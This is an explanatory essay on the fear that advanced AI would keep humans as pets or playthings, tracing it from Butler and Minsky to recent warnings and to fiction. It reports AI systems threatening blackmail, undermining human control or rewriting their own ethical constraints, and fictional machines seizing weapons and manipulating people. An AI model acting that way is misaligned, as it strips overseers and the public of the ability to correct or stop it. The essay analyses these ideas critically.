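# The fear that advanced AI would look down on humans and keep them as pets or entertainment

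## What does it mean to fear becoming an AI's pet?

The fear of becoming an AI's pet is the worry that artificial intelligence will one day be so much more capable than people that it looks down on them, takes charge of them, and keeps them for company, study or fun. It is much older than today's chatbots. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as saying that lucky humans might end up as the machines' pets. In September 2026 IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Researcher Claims Humanity Will Be Placed in 'Zoos' for 'Scientific Purposes'* reported a warning from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that advanced AI could turn humanity into a protected curiosity.

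On October 1, 2026, the American animal-rights group Rise for Animals published Lindsey Soffes's *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* Soffes wrote that people fear a smarter, more powerful entity will treat them the way they treat the animals they have decided are less intelligent and less important.

### Three claims inside one fear

Soffes's sentence contains three claims: AI will be far more capable than people, it will judge people inferior because they are less capable, and it will act on that judgement. The full fear depends on all three claims and the links between them, but each claim could be true while the others are false.

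The capability claim is about superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not one, because it cannot draft a contract or plan an election campaign. It does show that being outclassed is different from being scorned, since few players suppose that the software thinks less of them for losing. The commentator Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, complained that public discussion jumps from "vastly more intelligent than us" straight to extermination, as though every step in between were obvious. A superintelligence at odds with people might instead negotiate with them, deter them, make itself indispensable or leave. Superior intelligence likewise does not by itself imply that an AI would keep people as pets.

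The judgement claim is about contempt. In *Rejecting the Unworthy*, the psychologist Roseman (2018) starts from the dictionary definition of contempt as regarding someone or something as inferior, base or worthless. Here the word has a slightly narrower meaning, which is regarding someone as inferior and therefore as deserving less. For example, a surgeon shows contempt by ignoring a warning about a wet floor because it comes from a cleaner.

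The philosopher Macalester Bell gives a fuller account of contempt in her book *Hard Feelings*, as summarized in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On her view, contempt is directed at the whole person. The despiser compares themselves with that person, judges themselves superior, and ranks the person low by a standard the despiser cares about. Adults outthink infants without despising them, and a machine that outperformed people at everything would likewise have grounds for contempt only if it measured worth by performance.

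Contempt can also exist without superiority. Bell's example is racism, which is contempt for people based on their racial features, even though those features give the racist no real standing above anyone. Similarly, a mediocre chatbot could generate sentences that rank humans as lower beings, which would give some support to the judgement claim but none to the capability claim.

Contempt also does not determine how people treat those they despise. Bell argues that someone can feel contempt for another person and still acknowledge that person's moral and legal rights. She also holds that contempt typically leads people to shun its object, but owners do not shun their pets. If a superintelligence felt something like human contempt, it might be more likely to avoid people than to keep them as pets.

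Indifference, which means giving someone's interests no weight, can lead to bad treatment without any contempt or ill will. The stock example is how people treat ants. Rise for Animals recounts a television interview with Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which a news anchor said that she puts down poison for the ants in her kitchen without hating them. Soares imagined an AI using up the resources people need and saying it was "nothing personal".

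### Why the claims stick together

People run these separate claims together perhaps partly because of how contempt works among humans. *On the deep structure of social affect* (2016), which combines anthropology and evolutionary psychology, treats contempt as an absence of respect that arises from signs that another person is ineffective. In that state, people feel less compassion, guilt and shame, and more readily feel anger, disgust and mirth. So people with a low opinion of someone's abilities do tend to laugh at them and care less about what happens to them. The fear of becoming an AI's plaything attributes nearly the same pattern to a machine.

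Assuming without further argument that a machine would follow the same pattern is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human motives or feelings to something that may not have them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, describes an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and ruin them. A reader who concludes that the chatbot hated the user has anthropomorphised it. The report concludes only that the system produced outputs no one intended. It also defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and adds that such definitions don't depend on whether an AI is conscious.

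Still, a machine without feelings could pick up the link between ability and contempt. Sam Tucker of the animal-advocacy group Open Paws, quoted by Rise for Animals, points out that people often justify their use of animals by saying that humans are more intelligent. Companies train AI on human writing, and a system that absorbed this reasoning might apply it to humans less intelligent than itself. This is conjecture, since Soffes cites no test of how any AI system behaves towards people, and the conclusion suits her group's campaign. But the argument turns a loose analogy into a claim that researchers could test, so it would be premature to dismiss the fear as mere projection.

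### How researchers describe the danger

Specialists mostly discuss the claim about how AI would treat humans, and their terms don't refer to contempt. Their central term is alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the aims and limits its makers intend. Misalignment is the failure to do so. Bengio and colleagues give an example from a video game in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned a goal that fit its training but wasn't the one its makers intended, and this didn't involve any attitude towards them.

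These researchers worry most about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that affect them. For example, a city's engineers might hand the power grid to an AI and then be unable to switch it off, either because the AI blocks them or because nobody remembers how to run the grid by hand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both the possibility that people may passively cede control and the possibility that AI systems may actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals.

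Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the active version: an AI must have capabilities that would let it undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. These conditions refine the distinction between capability and treatment, and the popular fear leaves much of this out. The propensity could come from a badly specified goal, from a person who instructed the system to misbehave, or conceivably from contempt, among many other sources.

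Experts disagree on what counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found that they differ on basic points, including whether people could ever regain control. Some writers tie the danger to machines more intelligent than humans, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". If Russell is right, AI systems could end up managing people like pets without being superintelligent.

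### The fates people imagine

The treatment claim covers several quite different futures, and people who say they fear AI may have any of them in mind.

| Imagined fate | The AI's supposed attitude | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | Hostility, or a view of people as a nuisance | Their lives and any human future |
| Enslaved | People are tools or livestock | Their liberty and their labour |
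| Kept as pets | Fondness, with a low opinion of human judgement | Self-rule and equal standing |
| Exhibited or used for amusement | Curiosity or mirth | Dignity and privacy, as well as self-rule |
| Ignored | None | Any claim on the AI's care, and safety when they are in its way |

The specialist debate is mostly about death. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares heads, predicts in *The Problem* (2024) an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, and cites a widely endorsed statement on the risk of extinction. Enslavement appears more often in campaigning and fiction. Rise for Animals suggests that "human farming", in which machines breed and use people as commodities and labour, might be more frightening than extinction.

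The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* describes a broader set of twelve futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In one, called Conquerors, AI gets rid of humans because it sees them as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. In another, called Zookeeper, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Machines don't put people to work in any of the twelve, and the only slave is a superintelligence that humans confine and exploit.

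Being ignored may not be the mildest fate, although it sounds like it. The journalist Cook (2026), in *Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*, expects a superintelligence to have no more regard for people than people have for ants or spiders. Ants do well enough under human indifference in a remote forest, but not on a building site. The outcome in the last row of the table can therefore turn into the one in the first row without any change in the AI's attitude.

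### Why pets and playthings are a case apart

Becoming a pet or plaything differs from the other cases because the person survives, may live in comfort, and still loses something. An owner keeps a pet, feeds it and makes decisions for it, often with affection, and can end the arrangement at will. Many owners adore their animals, so a person could fear becoming the pet of a machine that is neither cruel nor scornful, if it holds all the power and does not regard people as equals.

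Wrye (2009) argued in *Beyond Pets* that being a pet depends on social relations and how the owner treats the thing, rather than on being a certain animal, which is why people can have virtual pets with no body. On this view, nothing about humans rules them out as pets. There are also historical examples. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan counted slaves, dwarfs, castrati and fools among the pets of the powerful, according to a 1984 Kirkus Reviews review of his book on the subject. Tuan called the pet "a diminished being" that serves its possessor's vanity and pleasure more than any essential need. The reviewer thought Tuan was too reductive in treating almost every use of power as self-centred, but his examples do not depend on that theory, since a favoured fool might eat well and still have no say in whether he kept his place.

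Tegmark's scenarios help to show what a comfortable captive would lose. In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, as Conn summarizes it, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. In the Protector God scenario, the AI makes people happy while preserving their feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In the Zookeeper scenario, humans are miserable. The AI has final authority in all three, regardless of how people feel or what they know about it.

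Bengio and colleagues define human autonomy as a real ability to form one's own beliefs, values and goals and to live by them, without improper outside influence and with worthwhile options to choose from. Feeling in control does not by itself meet that definition. People under the Protector God might pursue their own projects for a lifetime, but they could not tell which of their choices the AI had arranged, and they could not change the arrangement if they found out.

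A plaything is worse off than a pet because its keeper wants entertainment and has less reason to care about its comfort. The zoo in Kokotajlo's warning is somewhere between the two. According to IBTimes UK's headline, the zoo's purpose would be scientific, so the keeper would want the humans alive, but not necessarily free or happy.

Standard measures of AI risk do not capture losses like these well. Stix and colleagues rank loss-of-control events by severity and by how hard they are to reverse, using economic damage as a stand-in for both. Their worst category is human extinction, and they leave out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. A well-fed population with no power over its own future would be hard to place on that scale. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for this outcome more readily, noting that a permanent loss of control could lock in a dystopia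 or the complete marginalisation of humanity instead of ending in extinction.

### Which parts evidence can settle

How people weigh these possibilities depends partly on how the issue is framed. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a cause, a villain and a remedy. Rise for Animals blames human attitudes to other species, casts the people who exploit animals as the villains, and proposes to free the animals. Cook discusses the same technology but blames billionaires, for whom AI is a new tool for pursuing power and profit. The two frames direct readers' fear at different targets, though neither changes what a superintelligence would do.

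Researchers can already answer some questions about the fear empirically. Surveys can measure how many people expect AI to dominate them. Studies of news coverage can show which frames are common, and experiments can test whether present AI systems rank humans as inferior or treat them worse as a result.

Superintelligence does not yet exist, so arguments about whether it would form any opinion of people, or have a use for them, are based on how developers train AI and what an agent would need to achieve a given goal. Experiments on current systems help answer these questions only to the extent that later systems resemble them.

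Two people could agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether a safe and pleasant life under its kind keeping would be bad, because that is a question about values. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a person who lives at another's mercy is not free, however gentle the master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, argues that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad.

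## Who first said that machines would keep people like animals?

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, was probably the first writer to say so in print. On June 13, 1863, the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* published his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", which he signed "Cellarius". In it, he predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

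Parts of the idea predate Butler. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, quotes Benjamin Disraeli's 1844 novel *Coningsby*, whose narrator marvels at machines making machines. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection by imagining boats that could breed. The best boats for each purpose would multiply and the older sorts would die out. Gray drew no conclusions about what this would mean for people, but Butler did, having read *On the Origin of Species* soon after he reached New Zealand.

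### Butler's letter, step by step

The letter, which Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints in full, begins with how quickly machines had developed, from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had barely changed. Butler proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life that had followed animals just as animals had followed plants. He argued that machines were selected by their usefulness to people, as living things were by natural selection. His example was the watch, a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, which might one day drive clocks to extinction.

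Butler then asked what sort of creature would succeed humans as rulers of the earth, and answered that people were building their own successors. Every year engineers gave machines more power to regulate themselves. A familiar example at the time was the governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Butler thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for people. In the course of ages, he wrote, "we shall find ourselves the inferior race."

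Butler's machines do not look down on anyone. They have no jealousy, greed or ambition, and their minds are perpetually calm. The humans rank themselves below the machines, which they "look up to" as everything the best and wisest person could hope to be. So the earliest version of the fear includes superior machines and a sort of captivity, but no contempt. *Darwin Among the Machines*, as reprinted in *The Press* in December 1935, lacks even the passage about human inferiority and goes directly from the question about humanity's successor to the horse and the dog.

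Butler expected humans to be "probably better off" tame than wild. He argued that people treat their own animals kindly on the whole, and that eating meat has added more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away. He was a sheep farmer, which makes the argument hard to take seriously. It also offers little reassurance, since it counts animals raised to be eaten as better off.

Butler's second reason for expecting machines to treat people kindly is stronger. Machines would need people to deliver their young, feed them, nurse them when they broke down, and bury their dead or turn the corpses into new machines. He compared this dependence to Great Britain's reliance on animals. If every animal there except humans died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would do as badly or worse if humanity disappeared. Their kindness would therefore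 come from self-interest and last only as long as they needed human labour. Machines already helped to make other machines, and Butler allowed that they might eventually reproduce without human help, though he thought their days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" were very remote.

After describing how comfortable people would be under the machines, Butler ended the letter by calling for "war to the death". He urged people to destroy every machine of every sort and return to a primitive life. He treated the objection that this was impossible as proof that human servitude had already begun, so readers could not raise it without conceding his point. Butler never explained why people should fight a war to avoid being better off, but he called the arrangement bondage, which suggests that he objected to having masters at all, even kind ones.

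How seriously Butler meant any of it is uncertain. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, commentators still disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin's theory or criticise it. Two years later he argued the other side in "Lucubratio Ebria", a piece for *The Press* that opens with a late-night glass of hot whisky and water. He called it a mistake to treat machines as animals and expect them to triumph, and he blamed the mistake on "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself.

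In this second account, machines are extra limbs. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, a pocket-book is a memory, and a railway train is a giant foot that five hundred people can own at once. The rich can attach more of these limbs than the poor, and Butler wrote that other people respond to the rich with the "affectionate reverence which a dog feels for man". He immediately admitted that the sentence was open to question. The dog in this version is a person who reveres a richer person, and the machines only widen the distance between them.

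### The argument over domestication in *Erewhon*

Butler returned to England in 1864 and kept working on the idea. In a preface to the revised edition of his novel *Erewhon*, he recalled that the Cellarius letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel, published in 1872, describes a traveller's visit to a country that has banned advanced machinery. Chapters 23 to 25, "The Book of the Machines", present the treatise that persuaded its people to ban it.

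In the letter, a single writer promised people a comfortable domestication and then called for war. In the novel, Butler gave these opinions to two different groups. The treatise describes many people as ready to accept a future it calls dishonourable. It attributes to them the letter's argument that humans will be better off tame and that the machines will treat them well out of need.

He concedes a good deal to these opponents. He expects the change to be so gradual that it never shocks anyone's sense of what is due to a human being. Most people, he thinks, will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. But he sees one practical drawback, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* also describes. If machines make everybody equally powerful, physical strength will stop mattering for survival, and the human body could degenerate to little more than a remnant.

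He explains his own horror at the prospect, though, by appealing to self-respect. He says he would lose all of his if he believed that even a remote ancestor had not been human, and he feels the same about being surpassed in the future. Many readers in 1872 would have noticed the problem, because Darwin had published *The Descent of Man* the year before. Butler had tied his character's pride in humanity to a belief that educated readers were giving up, which makes the case for resistance look sincere and slightly ridiculous.

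A rival author in the novel answers that machines are only extra limbs for humans, as Butler had argued in 1865, but he loses the debate. The Erewhonians destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They choose that cutoff after years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen liked, which they also destroy. Some reviewers read these chapters as an attack on Darwin, which Butler denied in the preface to the second edition.

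Butler's reassurance depended largely on machines needing people, but the novelist George Eliot imagined machines that didn't. In her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), a fictional scholar foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They don't keep humans, who lose their work, then their vigour, and finally die out, leaving a planet full of intricate activity but without consciousness. Butler suspected Eliot of copying *Erewhon*, but *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she knew Darwin personally and could easily have had the idea herself.

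### Minsky and *Life* magazine

The best-known modern version of the comparison came from Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one of the founders of AI research. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life*, described a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California that could find a block on a platform, push a ramp into place, roll up it and knock the block off. The article quoted Minsky as predicting that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, and would educate itself to genius level a few months after that.

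The remark about pets comes near the end of a longer argument about control. The argument was that governments and companies would hand over more and more decisions to computers, including those about the economy and defence, because computers would make them faster and more cheaply. Programmers could instruct a computer to check each important decision for its value to human beings, but a computer that wrote its own programs could write one that cancelled the instruction. Darrach noted that it could do this without malice. Minsky compared switching off a system that ran a country's economy to cutting off the country's food supply, and added that doing so would leave the United States at the mercy of the Russians.

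Darrach warned that a computer in such a position might one day put its own efficiency ahead of its ethical duties and destroy the social order, or humanity itself. He then quoted Minsky, who said that people might never get control back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. Minsky concluded, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

Butler's machines would have kept people because they needed them. Minsky's computers would have no such need and would decide whether people lived or died, so survival would be a matter of luck. Butler saw domestication as a defeat, however pleasant, because the alternative was for people to go on ruling the earth. Minsky assumed that people had already been defeated, and compared life as a pet with death.

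Darrach's quotations may be inaccurate. He gave the mathematician Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. He also wrote that the robot, which understood about 100 words of English, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, given the right equipment and some advance programming. Other researchers told him that Minsky's timetable was probably wishful, though many of them predicted fifteen years, which was also wrong. Later histories of AI report that Minsky believed *Life* had misquoted him about the timetable. It is less clear whether he also disowned the line about pets.

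An American Heritage article (2001) on the failed predictions of early AI gave a second version of the line. It quoted Minsky as adding to a forecast from 1967 that within ten years "computers won't even keep us as pets." This version is earlier than the *Life* interview and bleaker, because it rules out even being kept as pets. Minsky may have used the image more than once, or someone may have misremembered the *Life* quotation. The worry behind it is easier to confirm. The IEEE Computer Society's *Marvin Lee Minsky* page quotes him calling it unreasonable to think that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop, and raising the question of whether people could keep some sort of control. So it's fair to credit Minsky with the thought, but the exact words depend on Darrach's account.

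Darrach closed by asking Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, for some reassurance. Quillian replied that he hoped humans and machines would cooperate, but that if they could not, his loyalties would go to intelligent life, "no matter in what medium it may arise."

### What Shannon said about dogs

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, is often quoted as saying that he visualised a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to humans, and that he was rooting for the machines. This popular version of his remark makes it sound as if he looked forward to that time.

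The original conversation is milder. In Anthony Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), a version of an interview for *Omni* magazine, the two halves of the quotation answer different questions. Liversidge first asked whether Shannon found it depressing that chess computers were getting so strong. Shannon, who owned a roomful of chess machines and had written a pioneering paper on programming them, said he did not. "I am rooting for machines," he said, adding that he had always been on their side. His wife Betty remarked that some people got very angry when he said so.

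The comparison to dogs came several questions later, after Liversidge asked whether Shannon could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon thought he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and he could imagine that people would one day be to robots "as dogs are to humans." In that context, the dog is mainly an example of a friendship between unequals. Shannon expected machines to overtake people, perhaps within a century or so, but he did not say he wanted them to rule.

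Later sources present Shannon's two answers as one quotation. Within days of his death in February 2001, *A sentiment from the late Claude Shannon, via Omni Magazine* (Fehlinger, 2001) passed on an obituary notice that gave them as consecutive sentences. *Omni* may have introduced the change, since the published interview differed slightly from the text in the *Profile*. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* gives them as a single sentence, and its headline calls the quote a warning about superintelligent AI.

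Shannon was not worried that machines would take over. When the journalist John Horgan interviewed him in November 1989, he thought it plausible that machines would be "beyond humans" in a few decades. But Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* quotes him as saying, "I think so long as we build them, they won't take over." Butler had made much the same argument in 1863, when he supposed that machines would go on needing people to produce their offspring, but he had also asked what would happen if they no longer did.

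### From Labradors to zoos

In 2015 the heads and founders of technology companies took up the comparison, and it reached a much larger audience. That March Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, discussed superintelligence with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on Tyson's programme *StarTalk*. Musk said that people would be like a "pet Labrador" if they were lucky. He was joking, but the joke was part of a warning, since he had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat the previous autumn. Like Minsky, he said that people would need luck to become pets, and he assumed that the alternative was worse.

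In March 2015, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told the *Australian Financial Review* that the future looked scary and very bad for people. He wondered whether humans would become gods, family pets, or ants that get stepped on. The thought made him resolve to treat his own dog well. He changed his mind about that future within about three months.

By June, when he spoke at a technology conference in Austin, Texas, Wozniak was no longer afraid. He still expected machines to become more intelligent than people, though only after hundreds of years. But he now argued that machines that intelligent would understand that they had to preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature. He said people would want to be the family pet and have someone take care of them all the time. The treatise in *Erewhon* was aimed at people who reasoned in almost exactly this way, except that they expected the machines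 to need human labour. Wozniak relied instead on the machines' wisdom. Musk has since argued that an AI would find humans interesting enough to keep.

More recent speakers have often compared humans to animals that are worse off than pets. In June 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, told a podcast that anyone who wanted to know what life is like when you're not the top intelligence should ask a chicken. A chicken, unlike a pet Labrador, is kept for what its owner can get from it. That August, at a conference in Las Vegas, Hinton proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts so that humans could control it, because a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

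Daniel Kokotajlo's warning about human zoos, in September 2026, is closer to Minsky's remark, because both men had worked on the technology that worried them. But Kokotajlo presented captivity as part of the danger, not as the lucky outcome Minsky had described. Butler had reassured his readers that people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness. Lindsey Soffes's article for Rise for Animals, published a month after Kokotajlo's warning, relies on readers believing that people treat animals badly.

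## How has fiction shown machines that rule, keep or torment people?

Butler, Minsky and Musk could compare people to pets without giving details, but a novelist or film-maker has to decide what the machines want, how they came to power, and what people lose under them. Contempt is a minor matter in most of the famous stories. The machines take over because they hate serving, follow an order too well, or have a use for human bodies, and very few of them want human company.

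### The servants who rebel

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which premiered in Prague in January 1921. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, traces it to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. In the play, a factory on a remote island mixes Robots from artificial flesh, a thousand to a trough, and sells them fully dressed for $150 each. Harry Domin, the general manager, expects their labour to make goods almost free within ten years. He wants to turn all of humanity into an aristocracy living on the work of "mechanical slaves".

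The engineer who designed the Robots left out everything a worker does not need. Domin explains that a working machine must not play the piano or feel happy. Ten years later Radius, a Robot with an unusually good brain, smashes some statues and refuses to work. He tells Domin's wife, Helena, that people are weaker and less skilful than Robots and do nothing but talk, and that he wants to be "master over people". Before he leaves, he adds that humans do unnecessary things. This is contempt much as Macalester Bell describes it, because Radius ranks people low by a standard he cares about. He got that standard from the factory, which had judged workers the same way.

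In their manifesto, Čapek's Robots call man a parasite and order one another to kill every human being, save the factories and go back to work. They don't plan to keep anyone. They spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do, and the Robot Radius tells him he will build for them and serve them. A year later they need him to make more Robots, because Helena has burned the instructions and the existing Robots last about twenty years at best, but he doesn't know how. The Robots discover only after the killing that they depend on people, as Butler's machines did.

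The characters disagree about why the revolt happened. Dr. Gall, the company's physiologist, blames himself. Helena had asked him to make the Robots more human, hoping they would understand people better. He altered a few hundred, and he believes that they became aware of their superiority and began to hate people. Busman, the business manager, replies that only one Robot in a million was altered. He blames the number of Robots, which the company had let customer demand determine. If Busman is right, the Robots' opinion of people made little difference. People had also stopped having children before the fighting began, so even obedient Robots might have ended humanity more slowly.

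### Robot revolt as a story about slavery

Writers often use stories about AI to explore other subjects. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) lists racism, colonialism, slavery and labour among them. In her chapter *Enslaved Minds*, Kanta Dihal, who studies AI in fiction, compares robot uprisings with the long history of slave revolts. She argues that people who achieved a life of ease did so by handing their work to an exploited underclass. Giving a machine only muscle power raises no comparable ethical problem, but a machine with a mind might be as justified in breaking free as a human slave.

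According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), audiences find the plot believable because they see servitude as incompatible with having a mind. Many presume that AI research is leading towards machines with minds, so they expect those machines to want freedom.

Much in *R.U.R.* supports this reading. When Helena says that her town council "engaged" some Robots as street-sweepers, Domin corrects her, because Robots are bought and sold. He offers to have his typist cut open to prove that she is a Robot. Helena's Humanity League wants to liberate the Robots and pay them wages, which the factory's managers find funny. After the first reports of revolt, Domin plans a factory in every country to make "National Robots" of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another and never unite. When Alquist asks the Robots why they destroyed humanity, Radius tells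 him to read history and says that anyone who wants to be human must slaughter and dominate.

The same plot can be told from the masters' side. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, found that the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s was about white men restoring their authority over robots "who should be their slaves". His book *The American Robot* (2020) has a chapter on the period titled "Building the Slaves of Tomorrow". Later films portray the rebels more sympathetically. *Blade Runner* (1982) follows a policeman who hunts escaped replicants, artificial people made as slaves for work on other planets. TRT World reads it as an allegory of slave revolts in Haiti and in Bahia, Brazil.

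Čapek's play, though, has a serious flaw as an account of slavery. His Robots have no wishes until Gall alters them, so before then they have no use for wages or freedom. Enslaved people wanted to be free without anyone altering them, though slaveholders often claimed they were content.

The play also makes the Robots enemies of the working class. When workmen in America rise up and smash the Robots, people give the Robots guns to use against them. Jordan treats the play mainly as a critique of mechanisation, in which humans become more like their machines. The English wording is also uncertain evidence, because the translator Paul Selver changed the play. According to a website on the play, *RUR*, he toned down the ending and combined two Robot characters into one, the Radius of the English version.

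Scholars also dispute how far race shaped real robots of the period. Westinghouse built one that looked like a Black man and called it Rastus. The literary scholar Louis Chude-Sokei concluded that by the 1930s people took the connection between Africans and robots for granted. Black Gate's *Telelux and Rastus* finds his evidence too weak for that conclusion. It suggests that Westinghouse may have wanted a softer, more human-looking machine, though it accepts that the company was naive about race.

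A broader theory treats the machine as a monster that embodies whatever its society fears. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies this theory to AI and argues that fear of the monster is often fear of ourselves. The theory fits *R.U.R.*, but it would fit almost any frightening story, so it is hard to test. The slavery reading is more specific and helps explain why audiences expect an exploited machine to hate its owners, although it can't show that a real machine would. It also explains much less about stories whose machines never rebel.

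### Machines that protect people from themselves

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), humanoid robots arrive in an American town and follow the one rule their maker built into them, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do the housework better than any person could. Then they stop people from driving, playing rough sports or using sharp tools, because people could get hurt. They treat unhappiness as harm too, and cure it with drugs or brain surgery.

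The humanoids' inventor tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful and harmless. The main character, Underhill, sees this and hurriedly assures them that he is happy too. He ends the story with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do. The humanoids don't look down on him, but they disregard anything he wants that conflicts with his safety, and they would operate on him too if he complained.

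The computer in the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) rules openly. The United States gives it control of the country's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so nobody can interfere. It discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. The merged machine then announces that it will end war, famine and disease, and has people killed for plotting against it. It tells its subjects that freedom is an illusion and that all they lose is "the emotion of pride".

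The film came out in the same year as Darrach's article in *Life* and draws on the same worry about handing defence to computers. Colossus judges itself more competent to rule than any human, and it could be right, since it does prevent war. Its designer, Charles Forbin, still refuses to accept its rule at the end, when he has almost no means of resistance left.

### Machines that torture people or farm them

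Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) comes closest to the fear of becoming a plaything. A military computer called AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. It starves them, sends monsters after them and alters their bodies and minds. When four of them die, it turns the survivor into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself.

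AM, the computer in Ellison's story, torments its victims out of hatred rather than contempt. It hates people because it is trapped, since its makers gave it a mind but no way to use it except to wage war. A machine that thought humans were beneath its notice would hardly devote a century to five of them. The story depends on AM's obsessive, very human grievance, which makes it the most frightening of these stories and probably the least useful as a forecast.

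In *The Matrix* (1999), machines grow people in pods, draw power from their bodies, and keep their minds occupied with a simulation of the late twentieth century. This makes no sense as engineering, since a body gives off less energy than its food contains, but it is more convincing as a picture of farming. The machines look after people only as far as the harvest requires, and most of the captives never find out what they have lost.

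One of the machines, Agent Smith, does despise people. He is a program that polices the simulation, and he compares humanity to a virus and complains about the smell. Most of all, he wants to leave the job and get away from humans, which fits Bell's point that contempt leads to avoidance. The machines keep humans for reasons unrelated to his opinion of them.

### Comfort, pets and one machine that leaves

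Life under the machines is much better in the Culture novels, which the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks published between 1987 and 2012. Vast artificial intelligences called Minds run the Culture's spaceships and artificial worlds. The humans there don't need to work, live for centuries and can do more or less as they like. The Minds seem to enjoy having them around. Banks presents this as a good society, but he gives its critics some strong arguments. The hero of *Consider Phlebas* (1987) sides with the Culture's enemies, despite their brutality, because he distrusts a civilization run by machines.

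*The Player of Games* (1988) has a more unsettling example. Gurgeh, a master of board games, travels to a cruel empire and plays in the tournament that decides who will be emperor. He learns afterwards that the Culture's machines had used him in a plan to bring the empire down. He never learns, though the reader does, that the drone that blackmailed him into going was part of the plan. Gurgeh gets home safe, but for several years he has been something very like a plaything.

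People's protections in the Culture depend largely on the Minds' customs. In *Excession* (1996), one ship reads human minds without permission, and the other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname. Their disapproval helps protect people, but humans could not enforce the custom if the Minds abandoned it.

The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) shows people with similar comforts and far less dignity. Seven centuries after leaving a ruined Earth, the passengers of a spaceship spend their days in floating chairs, looking at screens and drinking their meals. The ship's autopilot stops them from going home because a human executive ordered it to centuries earlier. When it tells the captain that they will survive on board, he shouts that he wants to live. People now use the image as shorthand for what AI might do to leisure. In an essay on life without work, Ward-Jackson (2024) thinks people are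 more likely to end up as WALL-E-style consumers than as Roman philosophers. The film has a more hopeful ending, in which the captain gets out of his chair and switches off the autopilot.

None of these people are straightforwardly pets. The best-known story about a human whose owner is fond of him is René Laloux's animated film *Fantastic Planet* (1973), which has no AI in it. It is set on a world of blue giants called Draags, who keep tiny humans called Oms as pets. In the opening scene, Draag children play with a woman until they accidentally kill her. A Draag girl named Tiwa adopts the woman's baby, calls him Terr, dresses him up and gives him a collar that drags him back to her when he strays.

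Tiwa loves Terr, but he remains her pet. The adult Draags periodically exterminate wild Oms as vermin, so how they treat a human depends on whether he has an owner. Terr escapes with a headset that Draags use to teach their children, and the Oms use what they learn from it to build rockets and fight back. The Draags had already been debating the Oms' intelligence, which did little to help the Oms. They make peace only once the Oms can hurt them.

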